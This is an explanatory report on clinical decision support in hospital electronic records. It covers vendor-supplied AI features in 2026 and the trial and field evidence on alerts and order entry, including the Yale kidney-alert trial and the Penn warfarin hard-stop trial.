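# Lessons from clinical decision support for AI features built into institutional software

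## Decision support, electronic records and the vendors that supply them

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, reminders, scores or suggestions while they work. Examples include a message that a patient is allergic to the drug a doctor has just selected, and a number on the ward list that estimates each patient's risk of getting worse overnight. Researchers built the first such systems in the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes them as slow, poorly connected to other hospital systems and mostly academic. Today decision support usually runs inside the electronic health record (the record, for short), the software where a hospital keeps patients' charts and clinicians order, document and communicate.

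Some of these tools follow rules that people wrote, such as showing a warning if the drug is X and the blood test is above Y. Others use machine learning to find patterns in past patients' data, and the clinician often cannot see how they reached a result. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2020 that machine-learning tools were not yet widely used, but in 2026 the largest American vendor of hospital record systems ships dozens of AI features.

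### The path of a drug order

When a doctor prescribes gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, for a hospital patient, the order goes through four stages. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety site, calls them ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. The doctor chooses the drug, dose and frequency; someone in the pharmacy reads the order; a pharmacist checks it for allergies and interactions and releases the drug; and a nurse gives it to the patient. Kaushal and Bates's *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)* (2001) cites a study of preventable drug injuries in adult inpatients that traced 56% to ordering, 34% to administration, 6% to transcribing and 4% to dispensing. Order entry, in which doctors type orders into a computer instead of writing them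 on paper, eliminates illegible handwriting and puts software in front of the doctor at the stage where most of those injuries began.

The software acts before the doctor has finished deciding. The order screen lists drugs and, once the doctor picks gentamicin, for example, fills in a usual dose, route and frequency. A busy doctor will often leave these defaults unchanged. The screen may also prompt for a linked order, such as a twice-weekly test of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. A poorly designed screen can also cause errors. Kaushal and Bates report that the layout of the potassium chloride screen at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston initially increased the number of dangerous orders that staff had to intercept. The hospital later found and corrected the fault.

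When the doctor confirms the order, the software compares it with the chart. Suppose the patient's last creatinine result was high. A passive alert would show a line of text beside the order and require no response. An interruptive alert would open a box that the doctor had to answer before continuing. A hard stop would block the order, and the doctor could not simply dismiss the alert. The more forceful designs are harder to miss, but they waste more of the doctor's time when the warning is wrong.

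The pharmacist then reviews the order, often with further alerts, and releases the drug. At the bedside, the nurse may scan barcodes so the software can check the drug against the patient and the prescription. Sutton and colleagues call a hospital "closed loop" when connected computers handle every stage. They found adoption relatively low, partly because of the cost.

Two other kinds of tool influence the order from outside this path. A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Epic's sepsis model does this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a high score might be why the doctor decided to order gentamicin. A language model can draft text, such as a chart summary for the doctor to read before ordering or a note afterwards. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, an Epic tool drafts plain-language explanations of test results,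 which clinicians can edit. Errors in drafted text are hard to spot. If a summary omits the patient's kidney disease, no alert box opens, and the doctor would have to check the chart to notice the omission.

### Who controls each layer

Several organisations help produce the kidney warning on the doctor's screen. The record's vendor is the hospital's platform vendor, which means it supplies the main software the institution runs on and can add features to it. The vendor decides which screens exist, where in the work an alert can appear and what the hospital can change. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at the Brigham who receive, approve or build alerts. One member of an approval committee said that staff sometimes settle for a pop-up because they cannot change the part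 of the record they would prefer to.

The rules about which drugs clash often come from a different company, such as First DataBank or Medi-Span. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* notes that informatics leaders at hospitals often have little or no control over the logic of these rules. A large institution can at least filter them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that Partners HealthCare, the Brigham's parent organisation, had about 5,000 active interaction rules from commercial suppliers, which its own committee had reviewed and approved. The choice of supplier matters a good deal. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes a hospital that replaced Medi-Span with a cheaper Korean product. The alerts kept the same passive form and appeared at the same moment, but the new product covered fewer drugs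 and gave no warnings about duplicate prescriptions or about drugs unsuited to a patient's disease. It was, however, updated weekly rather than monthly.

The hospital's configuration team decides which alerts run, who sees them and at what threshold. At the Brigham, several groups share this work. Clinical leads review requests, specialist committees decide on them, and an information systems group builds and maintains the result. The one information systems employee in the study said that updating the contrast dye alerts to match a new policy had taken months, and admitted that the team had fallen behind on reviewing alerts after launch. The study had a small sample from one hospital, and more than 400 people did not answer the invitation, so it is weak evidence of how common such delays are elsewhere.

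Clinicians have the least say over the design of alerts. A doctor can follow an alert or override it, but doctors at the Brigham wanted other options, such as personal settings or a way to set an alert aside and return to it later. A clinical lead there said that users could give feedback only through a comment section, where most of the comments were angry.

AI features can add another supplier. Epic developed its built-in note-drafting tool with Microsoft (Advisory Board, 2025). A fault in a drafted note may therefore start with a company that has no direct contract with the hospital.

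A vendor's upgrade normally goes through the hospital's configuration team before it reaches the ward. The team installs the new version in a test copy of the record, checks that local alerts and order sets still work, and then moves it to production, the live system that clinicians use. Some new features arrive switched off until someone configures them. Other changes are built into the version, so the hospital can delay them but not easily exclude them individually. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a similar sequence for an add-on. The hospital's Epic team enables the connection in a non-production environment, test users try it on synthetic patient records, and the hospital requests the production version only after that. This process can miss changes to a language model that runs on its supplier's servers, because the supplier can change the model without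 the hospital installing anything.

### How a few vendors came to supply most hospitals

In 2001 few American hospitals had order entry. Kaushal and Bates cite one survey in which 15% of hospitals had at least partly introduced it and another in which 13% had a system in place. The evidence in its favour came largely from institutions that had written their own software. Six of the eight main studies they reviewed took place at three institutions with these "home-grown" systems. The Brigham's system cost an estimated $1.9 million to develop and introduce in 1992, while a large commercial system could cost tens of millions.

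The HITECH Act of 2009 changed this by offering federal payments to hospitals and practices that made "meaningful use" of electronic records. By the end of 2015, according to PSNet, 84% of acute care hospitals had order entry, but only 40% had a system with integrated decision support. (The primer refers to "federal" hospitals, almost certainly a slip for "non-federal".) To qualify for the payments, hospitals and practices had to use certified software and meet deadlines, which probably favoured companies with a finished product over hospitals' own programmers. The Brigham itself has since moved to a commercial records system.

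Khan and Schnipper describe today's hospital market as dominated by a few vendors. The largest is Epic, a private company in Wisconsin. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) puts Epic's share of the acute-care market at 43.7%, and Epic claims more than 3,700 hospitals. A design decision at one company can now affect a very large number of wards. Vendor dominance also means that the early evidence comes from a different kind of institution than the typical user. Kaushal and Bates anticipated this difference and thought it an open question whether less committed hospitals buying off-the-shelf systems would get the same benefits as the pioneers.

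### What vendors ship in 2026

Epic groups most of its AI features under three named assistants: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing. At its August 2026 users' meeting, the company counted 120 AI features that customers could use as supplied. According to Fierce Healthcare's report of the meeting, more than 300 healthcare organisations use Art's chart summaries. A related tool, Chart with Art, drafts notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. Pennic (2026) reports in *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing* that nurses at the Miami Beach hospital use the tool at the bedside, and that no draft enters the record there until a clinician has approved it.

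*What Epic is signaling for 2026*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic plans for the charting tool to also prepare relevant orders, with suggestions based on laboratory results and guidelines. For the gentamicin patient, that would put the drug and dose on the screen before the doctor had opened a menu.

Ergo Visit, which Epic presented in August, combines several assistants in one outpatient appointment. Emmie exchanges messages with the patient beforehand through the portal, Art summarises the chart, and together they produce a list of possible topics for the physician. Hughes (2026) reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live and that five physicians elsewhere were piloting the tool. Epic also plans to build a predictive model called Curiosity into the record in March 2027. Epic trained the model on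 pooled records from its customers' patients, and twenty healthcare organisations are working to validate it.

Other products carry out tasks with less supervision. Epic's Agent Factory lets a hospital build AI agents (programs that perform a series of steps by themselves) without writing code. Epic expects to make it widely available in 2027, but autonomous agents already prepare inpatient pharmacy and infusion charts at Advocate Health, according to Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory*. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company added Connectors, which let its agents get information and perform tasks in other companies' applications.

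Outside AI products also connect to the record. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link between Epic and ChatGPT for Healthcare, which some hospitals can also embed in the chart. The Epic plugin is read-only for now, so it can retrieve notes, medications and test results but cannot place an order. In OpenAI's own evaluation, physicians rated responses safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings, or all but about 39.

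Most of the other published figures also come from Epic and its customers, and they mainly describe use, time saved and satisfaction. In one Epic survey, 68% of users said that summaries that included outside notes had shown them something new about a patient, but this figure doesn't measure how often summaries left something out. Some hospitals don't turn on every available feature. *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026) describes a hospital in Savannah, Georgia, that chose a gradual rollout.

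### Terms for measuring and managing these tools

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis score on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. The score flags 200 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Changing the threshold for flagging patients usually raises one measure and lowers the other. With a lower threshold, the score might flag 400 patients, including 45 of the 50 with sepsis, which would raise sensitivity to 90% but cut positive predictive value to about 11%.

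Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If a hospital uses the original threshold but only 10 in 1,000 of its patients have sepsis, the alerts will be less reliable. Assuming the score still flags 80% of patients with sepsis, and wrongly flags the same proportion of other patients as before, it will find 8 cases and raise about 167 false alarms, so its positive predictive value will be under 5%. This is one reason for local validation, which means testing a tool on an institution's own patients and data before relying on it there.

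The override rate is the share of alerts that users dismiss without doing what the alert advises. Dismissing an alert can be the right decision, so a high rate does not by itself show that doctors are careless. One Brigham clinician described charts that list opioids as an allergy because they once made the patient itch, which triggers a warning with every new opioid order. The danger is alert fatigue, in which users who see too many alerts pay less attention to all of them, including the useful ones.

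In a silent trial, a hospital runs a tool on live data but hides the output from users. It might record for a month which patients a sepsis score would have flagged, then look up which of them had sepsis. The Brigham does something like this with new alerts, usually for a few weeks and sometimes for up to a month.

Drift is a change in a tool's performance or alert volume caused by changes in patients, data or practice. If a laboratory adopts a new creatinine test that gives slightly higher readings, the kidney warning will appear more often even though the patients are no sicker.

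Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, as when a doctor signs a machine-drafted note that lists a drug the patient no longer takes. Sutton and colleagues include excessive trust in a system's accuracy among the possible harms of decision support.

Rollback means switching a feature off or returning to an earlier version, and giving staff a safe way to work without it. A hospital that discovers a wrong default dose for gentamicin might remove the default the same day and have pharmacists check every new order by hand until the correction is ready.

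### Four questions for the evidence

The practical questions about any such feature are these:

- How should a hospital pilot it, on which patients and for how long, before clinicians rely on it?
- What should the hospital monitor afterwards, and who should do the monitoring?
- Who can roll the feature back, how quickly, and what do staff do in the meantime?
- Who is responsible when it fails?

Responsibility for a failure is difficult to assign even when the software follows a simple rule. If the kidney warning never appears and the patient is harmed, several parties were involved. The doctor signed the order and the pharmacist released it. The supplier of drug knowledge wrote the rule, the hospital's committee set the threshold, and a recent upgrade from the vendor moved the field from which the rule reads creatinine. With a vendor's AI model, how much the hospital could have learned beforehand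 depends partly on federal disclosure requirements and partly on its contract.

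## Randomised trials of alerts

In a randomised trial of an alert, researchers randomly choose which patients, clinicians or wards get it. The groups should otherwise be alike, so if their care or health later differs by more than chance would produce, the alert is the likely cause. Researchers have run more than a hundred trials of decision support. Most measured whether clinicians followed the software's recommendations, and far fewer measured whether patients fared better.

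### Pooled results

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of averages compatible with the data, was 4.0 to 7.6. In the median control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so a typical system would raise the figure to about 45%, still less than half.

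The results varied widely. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported 62. Kwan and colleagues attributed 76% of the variation to real differences between trials rather than chance, and looked for features that might explain it. Alerts did 4.4 points better if clinicians could place the recommended order from the alert itself, and 4.8 points better if they had to acknowledge it and record a reason. Interruptive alerts did 3.2 points better than others, but chance could account for that. Trials in children's care reported much larger gains, but there were only nine. Allowing for the strongest predictors hardly changed the spread. A hospital therefore can't tell from the pooled result whether its own alert will help a lot or hardly at all, so it has good reason to test the alert locally.

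The trials also bear on a question that Kaushal and Bates left open in 2001, whether hospitals buying off-the-shelf systems would do as well as the pioneers. Kwan and colleagues found no link between the size of the effect and whether the system was home-grown or which institution used it. Trials on Epic's electronic health record reported slightly larger gains than the rest, but this difference could also be due to chance. These findings are reassuring, although hospitals that can run a trial are probably better staffed than most.

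Thirty trials reported patient outcomes, such as reaching a blood pressure target, bleeding or dying, and the median improvement was only 0.3 percentage points. An alert can work as intended and still change health too little for most trials to detect. For example, if an alert causes an extra 5.8% of patients to receive a treatment, and the treatment prevents one complication for every 20 people who take it, complications would fall by 5.8 ÷ 20, or about 0.3 percentage points.

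Clinicians also ignore many of these tools. A 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare Economist, found that clinicians used decision support about 34% of the time, and that only 12% of otherwise eligible studies reported use. Kwan and colleagues expected machine-learning tools to face the same limit and have only a modest effect on care if they reach doctors through ordinary alerts, however accurate the models are.

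Help from people can matter more than the software. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* (Xie, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at 30 American children's clinics that were meant to give parents advice on storing guns safely and a free lock. Clinics that had only a prompt in the record's note template did both at 22% of visits, compared with 49% at clinics that also had staff to help them adopt the programme.

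### Why weaker studies look better

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomised trials (62%) found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies (89%). Only 11 of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those reported a benefit.

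The 56 other studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital switched an alert on, and several things besides the alert can improve the "after" figure. Hospitals may introduce an alert after an unusually bad run of errors, and error rates tend to return to normal after such a run even without an alert. The alert may come with training or a new guideline that would have changed prescribing by itself. Winter patients differ from summer ones, and only 12 of the 56 studies clearly allowed for the season. Publication bias probably adds to the gap, since hospitals have little reason to write up an alert that achieved nothing.

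Still, Bell and colleagues' count is only a rough guide to how much the weaker designs exaggerate. There were only thirteen trials, and they tested different alerts from the other studies. The trials had faults too. Only two clearly concealed upcoming assignments from the people enrolling participants.

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, allow a closer comparison because researchers have tested similar alerts with and without randomisation. *Artificial intelligence and predictive models for early detection of acute kidney injury* lists a before-and-after study at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, where deaths among patients with the condition fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after decision support was introduced. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* that deaths among other patients did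 not change over the same period, which counts against a general improvement in care as the explanation. But if an alert prompts doctors to repeat blood tests, they will find more mild cases, and the death rate per case will drop even if the same number of people die.

Randomised trials have not confirmed the benefit. In the first, at the University of Pennsylvania, researchers assigned 1,201 patients to an alert and 1,192 to usual care. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports that the two groups did not differ in treatment or in a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and death. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of 2,208 patients in Nanjing that paired an alert with a set of recommended treatments. Doctors diagnosed the condition and intervened more often in the alert group, but those patients did no better.

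### The Yale kidney trial

Wilson and colleagues ran a larger trial with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. When a patient's creatinine rose sharply, Epic's software randomly assigned the patient to have alerts either displayed or silently logged. Displayed alerts popped up when a clinician who could write orders opened the chart. They named the condition and linked to a list of suggested tests, but gave no advice about the patient's own drugs.

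Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had died, received dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the control group. The confidence interval makes a benefit of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. Doctors did notice the alerts, because they ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% of the alert group, compared with 34.8% of the control group, and ordered slightly more urine tests for the alert group. Kidney specialists saw about 24% of patients in each group.

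The results were more worrying at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 59 of the 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the control group (8.6%).

The researchers tested whether fluid orders explained the deaths, since extra fluid can overload a patient whose kidneys are failing. They also tested drug exposure, specialist consultations, the kind of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts in the record. None of these accounted for the deaths. The remaining explanations are conjecture. The pop-ups may have distracted doctors from more urgent problems, or led them to act for fear of legal trouble. Larger teaching hospitals may also have had safeguards that caught the resulting mistakes.

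There are reasons to doubt that the alerts caused any deaths. The team had planned to compare the six hospitals, but it split them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be grouped in many ways, and one grouping may show a large gap by chance. Across the whole trial, 8.9% of patients died both with and without alerts. The extra deaths at the two smaller hospitals were offset by lower mortality with alerts at the other four, where 7.9% died with alerts and 9.0% without. Chance could have produced this pattern.

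Other evidence makes the finding hard to dismiss. Two years before the trial, the death rate among such patients at the non-teaching hospitals was also 8.6%, so the control group's rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start reduced the excess risk of death, but only to 58%. Wilson and colleagues write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", but their other description of the result, as hypothesis-generating, fits the evidence better.

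Whatever the cause, the trial's safety checks were poorly suited to detecting the signal. An outside board reviewed the data four times, but always with data from all the hospitals combined. A pilot at the teaching hospitals alone would also have missed it.

The Yale group then tested alerts about particular drugs in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023). *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a later meta-analysis, counts both Yale trials among the studies that cast doubt on whether alerts affect mortality.

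### The warfarin trial

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians kept ordering them together. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial of a stronger intervention. They and their colleagues had published the trial in 2010.

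The researchers assigned 985 clinicians to a near hard stop alert and 986 to the existing phone calls. The alert blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could bypass it by phoning the pharmacy or by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, an exemption they used only seven times.

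After 57% of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The same was true in the control group for 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

The researchers also checked every month for patients who had missed treatment they needed, and found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two received their warfarin one day and three days late. None of the four developed an infection or clot that the delay could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

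The alerts in that group concerned 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, had a needed drug delayed or omitted. It is unclear whether the benefit outweighed this, because the researchers had not established how many bleeds the alert prevented.

The trial's main measure could not have revealed the problem. If a doctor gave up on an urgently needed antibiotic and did not reorder it within ten minutes, the alert counted as a success. Bell and colleagues include this trial among the eight that found better prescribing. A hospital piloting a hard stop needs someone who reads the charts of patients whose orders were blocked and has the authority to switch the hard stop off.

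### Randomising patients, clinicians or wards

Patients are often the easiest unit to randomise, because the record can assign them automatically when a clinician opens the chart. The drawback is contamination, in which the alerts also influence the care of control patients. At Yale, alerts for the median patient reached seven clinicians, and a doctor who had seen an alert for one patient might have started checking creatinine more carefully in all their patients. Wilson and colleagues found no sign of this, but had enlarged the trial by 20% as a precaution.

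Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019), in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*, report a clearer case of contamination from NYU Langone Health in New York. They randomised patients to two versions of a flu vaccine alert, then discovered that almost every nurse had seen both. Contamination makes both benefits and harms look smaller. If a quarter of the effect leaks into the control group, a trial needs about 1.8 times as many patients to detect the remaining difference.

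Randomising clinicians, as in the warfarin trial, gives each clinician a consistent experience, so it suits tools that change how someone works, such as an assistant that drafts notes. But hospital patients usually have several doctors, who may be in different trial groups, and someone has to update the list of who is in which group as staff come and go. NYU's electronic health record could not assign alerts by clinician automatically, and Horwitz and colleagues judged it impractical to keep a list by hand.

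Randomising whole wards or clinics avoids much of the contamination but requires more patients. Patients on one ward share staff and habits, so 100 patients from a single ward provide less information than 100 from across the hospital. The trial therefore needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many patients, where m is the number of patients per ward and r measures how alike patients on the same ward are. With 100 patients per ward and an r of 0.02, that is almost three times as many. Kwan and colleagues found that 18 of 113 trials of this kind had not handled the grouping correctly, an error that usually makes results look more certain than they are.

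In a trial with a few dozen clinics, the groups can also differ before the test begins. Horwitz and colleagues reported that an alert about smoking worked best when its message was that doctors could bill for counselling. In *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) described three rounds of tests on NYU's smoking alerts, which found no significant difference between messages. The clinics that got the billing message had already been acting on 26% of alerts, compared with 21% in the other two groups, which may explain the earlier result. The team now checks baseline rates before randomising.

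In a staggered rollout, also called a stepped-wedge trial, wards switch the tool on one after another in random order until all of them have it. Until then, analysts can compare wards that have the tool with wards still waiting. This design suits a hospital that has already decided to buy the tool and has only one training team. If harm appears on the third ward, the hospital can stop before the fourth. The analysis must adjust for the date, because a winter surge or a vendor upgrade halfway through could otherwise look like an effect of the tool.

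Bell and colleagues' review includes a 2024 trial of this type in Dutch intensive care units, where alerts tailored to the units reduced high-risk drug combinations and shortened stays. Wilson and colleagues cite a British trial of the same type, covering 24,059 episodes of kidney injury, in which stays became shorter but deaths did not fall.

### How many patients a pilot needs

Suppose a hospital hopes an alert will cut a bad outcome from 21% of patients to 19%, and randomises patients individually. The usual approximation for the number needed in each group is:

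n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which is called its power. With rates of 0.21 and 0.19, the formula gives about 6,300 patients per group, or 12,600 altogether. The Yale trial took 22 months to enrol 6,030 patients at six hospitals. At that pace, this one would take almost four years.

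The same formula gives very different answers for other measures:

| What the pilot measures | Without the alert | With the alert | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended care, with the average gain in Kwan and colleagues | 39.4% | 45.2% | about 1,100 |
| Death, dialysis or worsening kidney injury | 21% | 19% | about 6,300 |
| Death alone | 8.9% | 8.0% | about 15,000 |

Most hospital pilots can therefore test whether an alert changes care, but not whether it saves lives. They can also detect frequent or large harms. The warfarin trial found treatment delays with only 52 patients because the delays were common and the researchers were looking for them. A pilot can easily miss rarer harms. If reviewers check 300 charts and find no delayed treatment, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

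### Can trials keep up with software?

A common objection is that software changes too quickly for trials. Wilson and colleagues enrolled their last patient in December 2019 and published in January 2021. In that time, a vendor can release several versions, and the supplier of a language model can replace the model.

NYU's programme is the best answer so far. It began in January 2018 and completed ten randomised tests of routine changes within a year. Its five-person team cost less than $350,000 a year. In one test, with 3,267 patients, phone calls after discharge made no difference to readmissions. In another, reminder letters about preventive care had no effect, and Horwitz and colleagues estimated that dropping them would save $25,000 a year. The tests relied on data the hospital already collected. Where the record system couldn't randomise patients, the team used workarounds such as phoning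 only those with odd record numbers.

Each round of testing alert wording took about four to six weeks, and failures were sometimes useful. Rewording the flu vaccine alert barely changed how often it appeared, about 23 times per patient per day, so Austrian and colleagues examined how it worked. Nurses had been dismissing the alert without realising that it would return. The team removed the dismiss button and later stopped the alert in units such as the recovery room, where it made no sense. Its frequency fell to 7.3 times a day, though the vaccination rate did not rise. The team did not randomise these fixes because it was confident they would help and didn't want to make nurses wait.

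The US Medicare agency has also adopted the approach, launching a programme of rapid randomised trials in late 2025. The programme aims to produce evidence within months, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Early Results From CMMI’s Rapid Cycle Innovation Program*. Researchers have also run randomised trials of newer tools, including sepsis models and AI scribes.

Horwitz and colleagues use quick tests only for frequent events and for comparing ways to deliver care that doctors already accept. They would test a treatment's safety in a conventional clinical trial. NYU's ethics board treated the projects as low-risk quality improvement, and patients and clinicians could not opt out. After the Yale and Pennsylvania trials, a hospital should be slower to assume that an alert is low-risk. Austrian and colleagues chose safety measures before each launch, a precaution that takes little effort.

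The objection is strongest for trials that measure mortality, which may well end after the tested version is no longer in use. An old result can still be useful if the design has changed little. Kidney alerts like Yale's were in wide use when the trial's results came out, and an upgrade to the electronic health record had interrupted the trial for only two weeks. If a tool's underlying model keeps changing, a hospital could withhold the tool from a random share of wards through several versions and log the date of each change. This would measure the effect of the service as the hospital receives it, including updates.

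Going without trials also risks wasting money. Before NYU began testing, it was spending more than $1 million a year on alerts, calls, letters and other outreach, and Horwitz and colleagues admit they did not really know whether any of it worked.

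## Field studies of order entry and hospital-wide rollouts

Most randomised trials of decision support test one alert at a time. Moving from paper to order entry changes the work of every doctor, nurse and pharmacist in a hospital, and hospitals have rarely tested that change in randomised trials. The evidence on whole systems comes mainly from researchers who counted errors before and after a launch, watched clinicians at work, or read staff incident reports.

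### Error counts at the Brigham

Bates, Teich and colleagues (1999), in *The Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry on Medication Error Prevention*, counted medication errors on three medical units at Brigham and Women's Hospital during one period before order entry and three periods after. Excluding missed doses, errors fell by 81%, from 142 to 26.6 per 1,000 patient-days. On a ward with 20 occupied beds, that would be a drop from almost three errors a day to about one every two days.

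Some kinds of error almost disappeared. Mistakes in how often to give a drug fell from 25.2 to 2.1 per 1,000 patient-days. Orders for drugs to which the patient had a documented allergy fell from ten in the first period to none in the last.

The decline was not steady, however, because of the potassium chloride screen. Doctors give potassium chloride to patients whose potassium is low, and too much of it can stop the heart. The published counts allow a rough separation of these errors from the rest:

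| Errors per 1,000 patient-days | Before | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors except missed doses | 142 | 51.2 | 74.0 | 26.6 |
| Potassium chloride dose errors | not given | 29.4 | 56.6 | 0 |
| Everything else | not given | 21.8 | 17.4 | 26.6 |

Most of the benefit had appeared by the first period after launch. Potassium errors caused by one badly designed screen made up more than half of the remaining errors in that period and about three-quarters in the next. They stopped once the hospital revised the screen.

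In the meantime, staff protected patients by catching dangerous errors. The rate of dangerous errors caught in time rose from 15.8 to 59.4 per 1,000 patient-days, then fell to 0.5 after the revision. Dangerous errors that nobody caught declined throughout. The injury rate was almost the same in period 1 (14.9) as before the launch (14.7), so a hospital that counted only injuries would have had little reason to look at the potassium screen. The injury rate was down to 9.6 by period 3, but that reflected a drop from 25 injuries to 18, which could be chance.

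Bates and colleagues had no comparison units that stayed on paper, so other improvements at the hospital may explain part of the fall in errors. Later studies also found fewer errors with order entry, but most have the same weakness. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis of 16 hospital studies, found about half as many medication errors with order entry as with paper, and about half as many preventable drug injuries in the six studies that measured them. Thirteen of the 16 studies were before-and-after comparisons.

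### Watching doctors use the system

Medical charts seldom record why a doctor chose the wrong dose. In *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, Koppel, Metlay, Cohen and colleagues (2005) looked for the reasons at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, later the site of the warfarin trial. Between 2002 and 2004 they shadowed doctors and nurses, held five focus groups, interviewed 32 people individually, and surveyed 261 house staff (doctors in training), who made up 88% of the system's users.

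The researchers identified 22 ways in which the system made medication errors more likely. Three-quarters of the house staff reported seeing each of them, and the researchers concluded that they arose weekly or more often. *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005) attributes ten of the 22 to the technology itself and its poor links to other hospital systems, and the other twelve to a mismatch between the software and the way clinicians worked.

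One of these arose because the order screen displayed the tablet strengths that the pharmacy bought, and some doctors read them as dosing advice. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 30 mg and the pharmacy stocks 10 mg tablets. A new doctor who sees "10 mg" may take it for the usual dose and prescribe a third of what the patient needs. The displayed number is correct, and the order looks plausible to the pharmacist.

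Another problem began with the layout of the patient's drug list, which could fill up to 20 screens. A doctor who wanted to raise a dose had to enter the new order and separately cancel the old one. If the old order was several screens away, the doctor might forget it or fail to find it, and the patient could receive both doses.

The third mechanism arose because the hospital had computerized only part of a process. Notices that an antibiotic order was about to expire still went on the paper chart. Doctors, who now entered orders on a computer, overlooked the notices, and some patients' treatment lapsed.

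Chin reports that supporters of order entry quickly objected to the study. They pointed out that it examined one hospital's use of a system first developed in the late 1960s. The manufacturer, Eclipsys, had stopped selling the system in the late 1990s, and the hospital had replaced it in 2004. Bates added that the study had not measured whether order entry raised or lowered the error rate.

Koppel accepted that newer systems had fixed many of these problems, but said he had seen them introduce others. The critics were right about the numbers, since a list of 22 risks doesn't show whether patients were safer with paper orders, and the Brigham's counts suggest that they weren't. The age of the software matters less, because the three mechanisms above don't depend on 1960s code. Any screen can display a number without explaining what it is for, and any hospital can leave half of a process on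 paper. Bates himself concluded that hospitals need quality control after they introduce a new system.

### Why incident reports don't give error rates

Hospitals also collect reports from staff who notice an error. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017) analysed 2,522 reports of errors in ordering drugs from six sites. Two pharmacists read each report and judged that 1,308 were related to the order entry system. In 171 of these, the software had contributed to the error, and in the other 1,137, a better system might have prevented it.

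The reports cover only the errors that staff noticed and had time to write up, and nobody knows what share of all errors that is. They also leave out the number of orders doctors placed and any errors the software prevented. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that order entry causes 171 errors for every 1,137 it could stop, or that it causes 7% of all ordering errors.

Suppose one hospital makes 500 ordering errors a year and its staff report 10% of them, while a similar hospital makes 250 and its staff report 40%. The second hospital will file 100 reports and the first only 50, although the second makes half as many errors. For the same reason, a rise in reports after a launch may mean more errors or only that managers have asked staff to be alert.

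The reviewers could determine why the error happened in only 403 of the 1,308 cases (31%). Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use* attributes this to a lack of detail in the reports.

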